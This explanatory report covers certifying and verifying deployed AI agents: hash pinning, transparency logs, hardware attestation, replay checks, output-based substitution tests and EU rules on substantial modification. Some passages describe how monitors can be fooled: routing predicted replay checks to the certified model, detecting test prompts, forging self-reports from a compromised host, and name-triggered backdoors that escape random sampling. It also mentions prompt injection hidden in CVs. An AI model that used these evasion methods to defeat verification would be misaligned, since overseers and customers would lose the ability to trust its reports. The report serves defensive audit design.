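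A stolen signing key is the worst case, because the thief can certify anything. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) objects for this reason to relying on an outside issuer alone to vouch for a model's hash, since an attacker who takes over the issuer can vouch for a substitute model. The paper proposes also checking how the agent behaves. Hood requires the issuer to revoke every certificate signed with the stolen key and issue replacements. Honest companies then lose their certificates too, at least for a while.

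### Public logs

A public log can expose certificates signed with a stolen key. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can only add entries. The operator hashes the entries in a Merkle tree, so altering an old entry changes the top-level hash. If relying parties reject any certificate that isn't in the log, a thief has to publish each forgery where the real assessor can see it. A log also makes it harder for an assessor to backdate a certificate or issue two with conflicting results.

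*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) is a published specification for such logs. It describes services that register signed statements about products. The draft went through more than 20 revisions before it became RFC 9943. According to the IETF, the specification is meant to make the issuers of these statements easier to audit and hold accountable.

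Hood's log for agent certificates is less developed. The issuer would put a receipt from the log into each certificate, but the draft leaves the method for verifying receipts to a later version. Until then, it forbids relying parties from basing trust decisions on whether a receipt is present.

The log's operator can cheat by leaving out an entry or by showing different lists to different readers. Independent monitors can catch the second trick by comparing the top-level hashes they receive. Even if the operator is honest, competitors can read the log to find out how many agents a company runs and what they do. Sharif suggests giving capabilities general names that reveal little about the business. Hood would let owners use pseudonyms that regulators could trace to the real company.

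If a log contains only certificates, a failed assessment leaves no trace, and a vendor can go from one assessor to the next until its agent passes. Luck then inflates the published result, as it did when Meta could choose among 27 private variants. A scheme can prevent this by requiring assessors to log every assessment before it starts. Each entry needs the vendor's name as well as the system's hash, because changing one comma in the prompt would give the next attempt a new hash.

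## Checking that the deployed system is the certified one

A relying party that has an agent's files can hash them and compare the results with the hashes in the certificate. A party that sees only the agent's answers has to rely on someone else's report or on external tests. The four kinds of check available differ in what a pass shows and in whom the relying party still has to trust.

| Check | What a pass shows | Whom the relying party must trust |
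|---|---|---|
| Operator's own comparison | The files that the operator hashed match the certificate | The operator and everyone who controls its computers |
| Remote attestation | One machine had loaded the certified software when it made its report | The chip maker and the verifier |
| Replay of recorded runs | The certified model gives much the same answers to a sample of past requests | Whoever kept the records and whoever reruns them |
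| Statistical test on outputs | The answers show no detectable difference from the certified model's | Whoever supplied the answers used for comparison |

### The operator's own comparison

At start-up, an operator can run a program that hashes the model files, tool definitions, prompt and settings, and blocks the agent from starting if any hash differs from the one in the certificate. This check takes few resources and catches honest mistakes, such as loading last month's prompt. It can't catch changes made after start-up, so the operator has to repeat the check.

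*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a prototype that makes the comparison when a request arrives from outside. Before the agent's model runs, the software checks which model is loaded, the name of the approved tool's code, and a hash of the system prompt. It hashes only the prompt, so a tool could pass even if someone had rewritten its code under the same name.

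The researchers attacked a simulated group of organisations, with 75 trials for most attacks. When they secretly replaced an agent's model without the comparison switched on, nothing stopped the substitute in any trial. With the comparison on, the software stopped it every time. The comparison also raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% when the system prompt was altered. Instructions hidden in documents succeeded about half the time with or without the comparison, because they don't change any of the parts it covers.

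In these experiments, the comparison ran in the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the check therefore guarantees nothing against an attacker who controls the machine. An intruder who can swap the model can also edit the comparison so that it always reports a match. Signing the result wouldn't help, because the same possibly compromised software would produce the signature.

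Their published package also lets the organisation an agent contacts do the check itself. The agent's host sends a signed report of the agent's model, tools and prompt, and the receiver compares it with approved values. The receiver no longer has to take the operator's word that a check took place. But the host still writes the report, so a compromised host can send a false one. The approved values also come from the agent's own organisation, whereas under a certificate they would come from an outside assessor.

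Gambling regulators have long used a more independent version of this check. A test laboratory records the hashes of the slot-machine software it approves, and an inspector can later hash the software in a machine on the casino floor and compare the results. US election officials can likewise compare the hashes of the software on their voting equipment with those of the certified version.

The inspector should bring the hashing program and get the certified hashes from the laboratory, not from the machine's owner. The inspector should first test the program with an empty list of certified hashes and with a deliberately altered file, because a program that reports a match when the list is missing will pass any machine.

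An assessor could visit an AI operator in the same way. But unlike a slot machine, which is a single box, a hosted model may run on thousands of servers, and the assessor can't tell which of them will answer tomorrow's requests.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation moves the measurement to a part of the computer that the operator can't easily rewrite. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains the process using the roles in RFC 9334, a published internet document on attestation. It has four steps:

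1. Measurement. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. A security chip adds each hash to a register, a small store that software can't simply overwrite.
2. Signed report. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. The random number stops the operator from sending an old report from a day when the machine was in order.
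3. Verification. The verifier checks the signature, confirms with the chip maker's records that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the register with the expected value.
4. Decision. The relying party acts on the result, for example by refusing to send patient records to a machine that failed.

The register works like a chain:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

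If anyone changes, skips or reorders a component, the final value is different. The assessor could calculate the expected value for a certified system and put it in the certificate.

An attestation report covers only what the machine measured. Sokolov notes that many start-up measurements leave out the model, so the operator has to add the model's files. Zhou similarly points out that an agent on an attested machine can still gain new tools. The tool manifest and system prompt therefore need measuring too.

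The report also describes a single machine. When Anthropic's traffic system sent requests to the wrong servers, a correct report from the right server would not have revealed the error. The relying party needs some way to link the answer it received to the report.

Sokolov proposes such a link for agents' action logs. Normally the agent's own software signs its log. If somebody swaps the model, the log can be complete and correctly signed but still describe the wrong system. In the proposal, the chip's signed report includes a hash of the action's outcome and the verifier's random number, which ties the outcome to the machine's state at that moment.

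A small experiment tried four cases:

- With an unchanged machine and a fresh report, the verifier returned "Attested".
- With a different model hash, the signature was valid but the register didn't match, and the result was "Contested".
- With an old report in reply to a new request, the result was "Expired".
- With a false outcome attached to a genuine report, the verifier rejected the pair.

This shows that the steps fit together, but it provides little evidence about security in practice, because Sokolov simulated the chip in software and used a made-up value in place of a real model's hash.

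TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a larger effort, an open specification for hardware-backed records of what an agent did. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification.

A TRACE record links the environment an agent ran in to the software it executed, the policies that applied, and the tools and class of data it used. The specification combines the roles defined in RFC 9334 with a standard format for signed claims and a public log like those described earlier. It also uses an AMD feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so the cloud company's administrators can't read it. If each record carried the certificate's top-level hash, a relying party could check individual actions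 against the certified system.

Developers downloaded TRACE's reference library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, but that doesn't show how many agents produce such records. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, so it gains if customers come to expect this kind of evidence.

Even with attestation, the relying party has to trust the chip maker, the verifier and the way both protect their keys, as Sokolov acknowledges. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware.

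*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but that readiness assumes the operator cooperates, and none was rated adequate against an operator with a state's resources. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person who rated seven of the methods agreed on five. Attestation probably protects a relying party well against careless operators and ordinary intruders, but it is weaker against an owner who is determined to cheat and has physical access to the machine.

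### Replaying recorded runs

Many hosted models come without attestation, and for these Zhou suggests replay. The operator records each request, the settings and the answer. A verifier later runs the certified model on some of the recorded requests and compares the answers. Replay depends on accurate records, so whoever sends a request signs a hash of it. The agent then can't misreport the request later.

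An exact comparison of outputs usually fails even when nobody has cheated. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although it always picked the most probable token.

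Their method avoids this problem by checking the original answer token by token instead of generating a new one. At each step, a model gives every possible token a score. Common serving software adds a random number to each score, multiplied by the temperature (the setting for how random the output is), and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

The random numbers come from a seed, or starting value. If the host shares its seed, the verifier can calculate which token should have scored highest and how far below it the host's token scored. A tiny gap suggests rounding, while many large gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

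With an honest host, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the host stored the weights at 4 bits instead of 16, the verifier detected the change almost every time within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Checking is faster than generating because the verifier can process a whole answer at once.

The verifier needs the model's weights to use this method, so a customer can check an open model, but checking a closed one requires the developer to give an auditor access. Small changes are also harder to detect when honest hosts use different chips. Karvonen and colleagues struggled to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0 for one model run on two types of chip.

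A mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer would make replay unnecessary, but one cited system takes about 44 minutes per token for a small model.

### What a run of passed replays proves

Zhou gives a formula for how much a verifier learns when every replay passes. If the deployed model gives a clearly different answer to a share *d* of all requests, a randomly chosen check passes with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent checks all pass with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*.

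If *d* is large, a long run of passes is very unlikely. The verifier picks an error level α, such as 0.05, and rules out every value of *d* that would make the run less likely than that. The values that remain satisfy

(1 − *d*)^*n* ≥ α

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives

*d* ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*)

For 100 passes and α = 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 3%. The same formula gives the earlier figure of 5% after 60 clean updates.

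| Checks, all passed | Limit on *d* at α = 0.05 | Limit on *d* at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

At three percent, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could answer 300 of them differently, and those might be the ones that matter most. A random sample would almost never trigger a backdoor that activates only when one customer's name appears.

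The formula also assumes that the host can't predict the checks. If the host knows which requests the verifier will replay, it can send those to the certified model and the rest to a cheaper one. The verifier should therefore choose requests at random from the signed records, after the host has answered them.

Zhou tested replay on three small open models with backdoors added by extra training. In each of 357 test configurations, replay detected the altered model at least 90% of the time, because the extra training had also changed the model's ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could change those answers less.

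When several agents pass work along a chain, the verifier must be able to replay all of them. Suppose one agent reads invoices and another approves payments. Replaying the second agent can show that it handled its input correctly, but if the verifier can't replay the first, that input may have come from an uncertified model.

### Models that don't repeat themselves

How well replay works depends on how consistently the genuine model answers. Zhou repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models from seven providers at temperature zero and measured the share of character positions at which two answers agreed.

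| Model | Average agreement with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Answers from different models matched at 11.4% of character positions on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers match each other clearly more than that, but Kimi K2.5's match each other barely more than they match another model's. This is partly because an extra word near the start of an answer shifts every later character, so two nearly identical answers can get a very low score.

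The verifier has to decide how much agreement counts as a pass. At the best single threshold for the whole set, 0.146, the rates of rejecting the right model and accepting a wrong one added up to 43%. For prose, Zhou suggests a threshold of only 0.10. That is below the average agreement between different models, so a substitute could often pass. A run of 100 passes at that threshold would prove little, whatever the formula gives for *n* = 100.

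A strict threshold causes the opposite problem, since the formula requires every check to pass. If the genuine model passes each check 90% of the time, its chance of passing 100 in a row is about 0.003%. The verifier therefore has to allow some failures, and each one raises the limit on *d*. Five failures in 100 checks raise it from 3% to about 10% at α = 0.05.

Zhou recommends combining four measures of similarity and setting thresholds for each model and type of task. An assessor could set these thresholds during certification by running the tested system several times on the same requests and recording in the certificate how much the answers vary. For open models, the token-by-token method is usually better, because it doesn't depend on two whole answers being alike.

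### Testing the answers from outside

A customer with no records, seeds or hardware reports can still compare a service's answers with those of a genuine copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They collected answers from the weights that Meta had released and from 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, and compared them position by position:

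difference = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same model, the result is close to zero. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be compressed weights, a hidden watermark or a software fault. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed his role and didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

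Each audit cost less than a dollar and used about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. In simulations with that many answers, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

A dishonest provider can try to evade such tests by recognising test questions and answering them with the right model, or by randomly mixing that model's answers with those of a substitute, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Tests that use only the output text detect some of these tricks but not others. The probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens are stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

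Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make the test questions harder to recognise by making them look like ordinary traffic. They send each question to the service once and rank the answer among many, typically 100, from a genuine local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

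The tests of Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues can also reject honest providers. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, with different prompts, sampling settings and number formats. When they switched off the model's reasoning, both tests rejected the service every time, even though the weights were correct.

Collecting more evidence led to more false accusations, because a larger sample shows a harmless difference more clearly. With four times as many tasks, the rate of false accusations rose from 24% to 37% in a test that Lu and colleagues built themselves. Raising the tolerance didn't work either, because some honest changes affected the agent's behaviour more than compressing or lightly editing the weights did. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration missed all three altered models they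 tried.

One solution is to list the permitted configurations in the claim. A service passes only if a single configuration on the list is consistent with all the evidence. Across 18 experimental settings, this kept false accusations within the preset limit and separated substitutes from honest services almost perfectly.

Detailed certificates make it easier for an outside tester to detect when the deployed system differs from the certified one. If a certificate names only "Qwen3.5-27B", the tester has to allow for every reasonable way of running that model. If it also specifies the prompt, reasoning mode and number format, the tester has only one configuration to compare with and can flag smaller differences.

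Some providers might use a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. If they use it for 10%, a sample of 200 answers contains only about 20 from the cheaper model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for those few. They use a genuine copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Because an honest provider's settings influence every answer, they correct for any shift that affects the whole batch, then count the answers that remain very surprising.

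With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. False alarms stayed below 7% at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. After Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same honest variation, those tests detected none of the main substitutes on short answers. An audit cost at most 16 US cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

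But the method missed some changes that matter for a certificate. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release and the sample grew to 400. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed when the answers were short.

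Agents are harder to check because a service may return only a tool call, with no text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses. It caught all 630 substitutions tested but wrongly flagged 7% of honest services that had added a system prompt. When Lu and colleagues adapted the method to their own list of configurations, it worked perfectly for three of eight claimed models but was much less reliable for others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

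### Watching for a change since the test

Relying parties often need to know only whether a service's model has changed since the assessor tested it, not which model it is. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check this that uses few tokens and works even on closed models.

One way to check a deployed model is to find prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these sometimes produce one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that only one of the tokens appears. Someone who records the pattern at the start can detect a change from a handful of one-word answers.

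Setup takes 50 answers to each of five prompts. Each check then sends every prompt three times, for a total of 15 short requests. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to a prompt a quarter of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model would do this on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the host confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Hourly checks would have cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

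An assessor could record these patterns on the last day of testing and attach them to the certificate. Customers could then check a hosted model without seeing its weights, but publishing the prompts would let a dishonest host prepare for them. The assessor could instead keep the prompts secret and run the checks itself.

An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether it matters, since either a new model or a new version of the serving software can break a tie. The method also failed to find suitable prompts for about a fifth of the endpoints examined, and it doesn't work on a service that hides the start of the model's output.

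### How far a passed test should raise confidence

When hashes computed from the running system match, the chance *s* that the system is the tested one is close to 1. A statistical test moves *s* by less. In the earlier invented example, *s* had fallen to 0.28 after a year. Suppose a customer then runs an output test that catches 70% of changed systems and wrongly flags 7% of unchanged ones. If the service passes, the new value is

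*s* = (0.28 × 0.93) / (0.28 × 0.93 + 0.72 × 0.30) ≈ 0.55

With the earlier values of 0.95 for *p* and 0.6 for *q*, passing the test raises confidence from 0.70 to about 0.79, so the hospital that required 90% confidence would still have to reject the agent. If the test flags the service, *s* drops to about 0.04 and confidence to 0.61.

Repeating the output test would help less than the first run did, because it will probably miss any change it missed before. The customer would learn more from a different kind of check, such as a replay or a hardware report, that can detect changes the output test tends to miss.

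## Deciding which changes end an approval

Every edit changes the hash, but only some edits matter to what the assessor certified. If every mismatch permanently ended the approval, companies would stop updating their systems or stop applying for certificates. But the hashes would be of little use if companies could decide for themselves which mismatches to ignore.

Strictly speaking, a pinned certificate never covers a changed version. The scheme's rules must therefore specify how the certificate can be extended to a changed version, how much testing that requires, and what relying parties should do in the meantime.

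### From mismatch to decision

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Detect the change. Either a routine hash check fails or a supplier announces an update, and the company tells the assessor.
2. Identify the component. The tree of hashes leads to the part that differs, and the stored canonical text shows the exact edit.
3. Compare the edit with a list of changes that the assessor approved in advance. The certificate should contain the hash of this list, so that nobody can lengthen it later.
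4. Retest the claims that the change could affect.
5. Decide what happens to the certificate.

| Decision | When it fits | What it means for a relying party |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | The change is on the approved list, or could not plausibly affect any claim | The certificate covers the new hash, and the old results still apply |
| Supplement | The assessor repeated some tests and the system passed | The certificate covers the new hash, with new results or conditions |
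| Suspend | A claim is in doubt and a test is pending | Treat the system as uncertified for now |
| Withdraw | A claim has failed, or the system now has a different use | Stop relying on the certificate |

Until the assessor decides, the company can usually go back to the old version, which still matches the certified hashes. But if the update repairs a serious flaw, the assessor may have to suspend the certificate for the old version too, even though every hash matches.

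The fourth step requires the most judgment, because somebody has to know which claims depend on which components. The assessor can record this during the original test. For CV Ranker, the agent in the earlier example certificate, the claim about changed names clearly depends on the model, the system prompt and `read_cv`. It also depends on the serving stack, which is easier to forget.

The assessor should compare each update with the certified version, not with the previous version. CV Ranker's rate in the name-swap test was 1.5%, and the certified limit is 2%. Suppose the assessor accepted any update that added no more than 0.2 percentage points to the previous version's rate. Three updates could each add 0.2 points and pass, bringing the rate to 2.1%.

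CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for EU law. Authorities would periodically check whether a series of small updates had together changed the system substantially, even if no single update was significant. It adds that regulators should weigh these checks against the extra work for companies.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a high-risk system to go through its conformity assessment again. This assessment is the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the definition in point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a change made after the system reaches the market or enters service is substantial if two things are true:

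- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus amendment changed some definitions in Article 3 but left this one alone.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. Evidence of it includes the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertisements. A company could therefore change its system's purpose, in the legal sense, by marketing the system for a new use.

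Article 43(4), as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if the current user keeps the modified system. CERRE explains that a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CV Ranker doesn't learn from the applications it reads, so its provider couldn't use this exception. The provider could still argue that a planned update falls outside the definition, because the definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

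Article 3 refers to changes that affect compliance, but the recital explaining it is broader. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), follows the recital's wording. It also applies the words about foreseen changes only to compliance, so it treats any change of purpose as substantial, even a planned one.

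Point 4.7 of Annex VII sets a lower threshold for reporting changes to a notified body. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, even one that needs only a supplement to the certificate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must also report such changes if it "otherwise becomes aware" of them. This would include a supplier's unannounced model update, which a provider is much more likely to notice if it checks hashes. Point 4.7 has no explicit exception for planned changes.

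The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk, but the Act lets providers of hiring systems assess themselves, so CV Ranker would never go to a notified body. Once the high-risk rules apply to these systems in December 2027, CV Ranker's provider would decide alone whether an update was substantial, and an authority might later disagree. CV Ranker's certificate from an outside assessor is voluntary, so the certification scheme can set stricter rules.

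### What guidance exists so far

The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification. The amended text of *Article 96*, as shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets no deadline for them, although another set of guidelines in the same article is due by August 1, 2027. In June 2026 CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. By then the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

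CERRE suggests that providers can learn from three existing texts in the meantime. The Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Guidance on medical devices includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, the question is whether an update introduces new routes of attack or makes known risks more likely or more severe. Because that law covers only security, CERRE recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds.

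### CERRE's hiring and hospital cases

CERRE sorts changes that can affect a system's risks into four layers. The first covers changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. The second covers changes to the system around the model, such as its tools, data sources and system prompt. The third covers changes to safeguards such as filters, and the fourth covers organisational changes, such as a change in who supervises the system.

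Hashes can cover much of the first three layers but not the fourth. CV Ranker was certified on the assumption that a recruiter reads every CV. If the company that uses it cuts its recruiting staff and the remaining recruiters read only the top five, all eleven hashes still match. The assessor can learn of this change only by asking the company or requiring it to report such changes.

CERRE gives a hiring example of the same problem, in which a retailer buys a system that the vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. It also describes four smaller changes that are harder to judge.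 The table lists them and adds the hashes that would reveal each one.

| Change | Would a hash reveal it? | Why it is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its jobs | No | It is still hiring, but the system affects more kinds of people |
| The retailer retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications | Yes, the model's | Accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups |
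| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Yes, the settings' | The risks may change without new code or training data |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Yes, if the certificate pins the model itself and not its name | Accuracy changes significantly, but the vendor may have planned for it |

The most common of these changes for AI agents is probably a supplier swapping the model. According to CERRE, whether the swap requires a new assessment depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. Two vendors could therefore make the same swap, and only the one whose initial assessment had not anticipated it would need a new one.

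In the hospital case described earlier, a problem arises even though every system follows the rules. The full chain contains the risk estimator (System A), the alarm system (System C) and two more systems from other vendors. System B uses A's estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

The update to A can therefore disturb both B and C, and any error in C's output also reaches D. But A's vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the update is probably not substantial.

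CERRE finds that the Act mostly does not specify how companies in such a chain should notify each other. Pins partly solve this. If C's certificate lists the version of A that supplied C's test data, an update to A also causes a mismatch in C's check, so C's vendor knows to retest its alarm threshold. The hospital has to arrange this, because it may be the only party that knows how the four systems connect.

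Gradual releases make changes harder to detect, because providers often send a random share of users to a new version before releasing it to everyone. CERRE considers it unclear whether EU law treats such a trial as research or as deployment of a modified system. Under a pinned certificate, the new version is uncertified, so the operator should either leave customers who rely on the certificate out of these trials or log which requests the new version handled.

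CERRE, whose members include regulators and technology companies, argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial. This would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series that contains the analysis. However, CERRE's cases also show where that approach can fail.

### Two regimes that plan for updates

Regulators of medical devices and cars already approve products whose software will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

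- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for each change, with the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that count as a pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release an update that follows it. For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, and to release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed test set. A version that finds 90% falls outside the plan. So does a new feature that detects tumours, because a plan can't give the device a new intended use.

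United Nations Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates, requires carmakers to have a certified process for managing updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. The regulation also uses an identifier called RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation, such as 79 for steering. The identifier represents all the software relevant to the vehicle's approval under that regulation. If an update requires the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, the carmaker must change the identifier. An inspector can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port.

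The carmaker chooses the identifier, so it could stay the same while the software changes. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring a register that links each identifier to exact software versions and to data for verifying their integrity. A hash is the obvious choice for that data. The carmaker must also protect the identifier on the vehicle against unauthorised changes.

| | FDA change control plan | UN Regulation 156 |
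|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Intended use, permitted changes, test methods and pass marks | Characteristics covered by the approval, and the identifier for their software |
| What may vary | The model, within the plan | Software that doesn't affect the approval, and fixes that need no extension |
| Who judges an update | The maker, by the authorised tests | The carmaker first, then the authority if the approval is affected |
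| What an outsider can check | The device's version and the public description of its plan | The identifier on the vehicle |

The two approaches would work well together for an AI agent. The FDA's plan defines in advance which updates are acceptable, but a hospital can't use the plan alone to confirm that its machine's software followed it. The vehicle identifier shows which approved state a car should be in, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the next update. An AI certificate could include a plan with pass marks for updates, and the assessor could add the hash of each version that passes to a public list.

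### Four changes to the CV-ranking agent

Suppose CV Ranker's assessor has approved in advance, with conditions for each, spelling corrections and security patches to the serving stack. Four updates then arrive.

| Update | Component hash that changes | Tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of `save_ranking` now says "finished" instead of "finshed" | `save_ranking` | None at once; included in the next full test | Extend |
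| A patch closes a security hole in the serving program | Serving stack | Short comparison at once, full name-swap test within 14 days | Provisional approval, then extend or suspend |
| The company moves to a newer snapshot of the open model | Model files | All of them | Keep the old version until the new one passes, then supplement |
| The company adds a `send_email` tool | A new entry under the tools | New tests for a new use | Block the tool, or suspend |

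A person, rather than software, should review the spelling correction, because even a one-letter edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "now eligible" becomes "not eligible". Reading the changed sentence takes a few seconds, and the assessor can collect such corrections until the next full test.

The security patch should not change the rankings, so the company can run the same applications through the old and new versions and compare the results. The assessor first has to measure how often the old version gives different results on repeated runs, since rounding may cause a few harmless differences. If 200 rankings all match, the replay formula from the previous section gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the share that would differ. Each name-swap pair needs two rankings, so up to 3% of pairs could still be affected. The comparison therefore cannot guarantee a limit of 2%, and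 the full test has to follow.

A new model puts every result in doubt, including those for properties that nobody expected to change. Luck also matters more when the model changes. A model with a true rate of 2.5% would stay within the limit of 24 pairs in 1,200 about 15% of the time. If the company tried five such models, the chance that at least one passed would be about 57%. The assessor should therefore record every attempt and require a larger test after a failure.

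The company holds the open model's files, so it can keep the old version in service during the test. A company that rents its model may have less time, because the provider can retire the old snapshot.

The email tool is the only one of the four that clearly changes what the agent is for. The certificate covers ranking applicants when a recruiter reads every CV, but an agent that can email applicants could reject them before a recruiter has read their CVs. It could also send data out of the company if a CV contained hidden instructions. The name-swap test measures neither risk.

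Until the assessor has tested the new use, the client software can hide the tool from the model, and the certificate still covers everything else. Unless the provider had planned it, the new use would probably be a substantial modification under the AI Act, particularly if the provider advertised that CV Ranker now answers applicants.

### Do pins delay security fixes?

The most serious practical objection to pinning is that it can discourage security patches. If a patch ends the approval, a company may leave a known vulnerability unfixed to keep its certificate. A careful company that patches every week would then have a worse certification record than one that hasn't changed its system for a year.

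Waiting has a cost that the assessor can at least estimate. If *h* is the chance on any one day that an attacker uses the hole, the chance of an attack during a review of *t* days is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 1% and the review takes 14 days, so the chance of an attack during the review is about 13%. If an untested patch has a 2% chance of breaking the certified property, installing it immediately is better unless breaking the property would do more than six times as much harm as an attack. For an obscure hole with an *h* of 0.05%, the chance of an attack is only 0.7%, and waiting is better if the two harms are equal. A single deadline for all patches would be wrong for one of these cases.

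Emergency provisional approval deals with the urgent case. The assessor could allow the company to install a patch at once under these conditions:

- The publisher has signed the patch and publicly described the hole it closes.
- Every other hash still matches.
- A short comparison finds no unexplained difference.
- The approval ends after 14 days unless the full test has succeeded.

The certificate's status page should show "provisional", so that a cautious relying party can use another system in the meantime. The public description matters because a vendor might abuse the procedure by describing a new feature as a security fix. The signature and the comparison matter because an update can itself be an attack, as with the malicious version of LiteLLM. A company in a hurry is more likely to install such a version without checking it.

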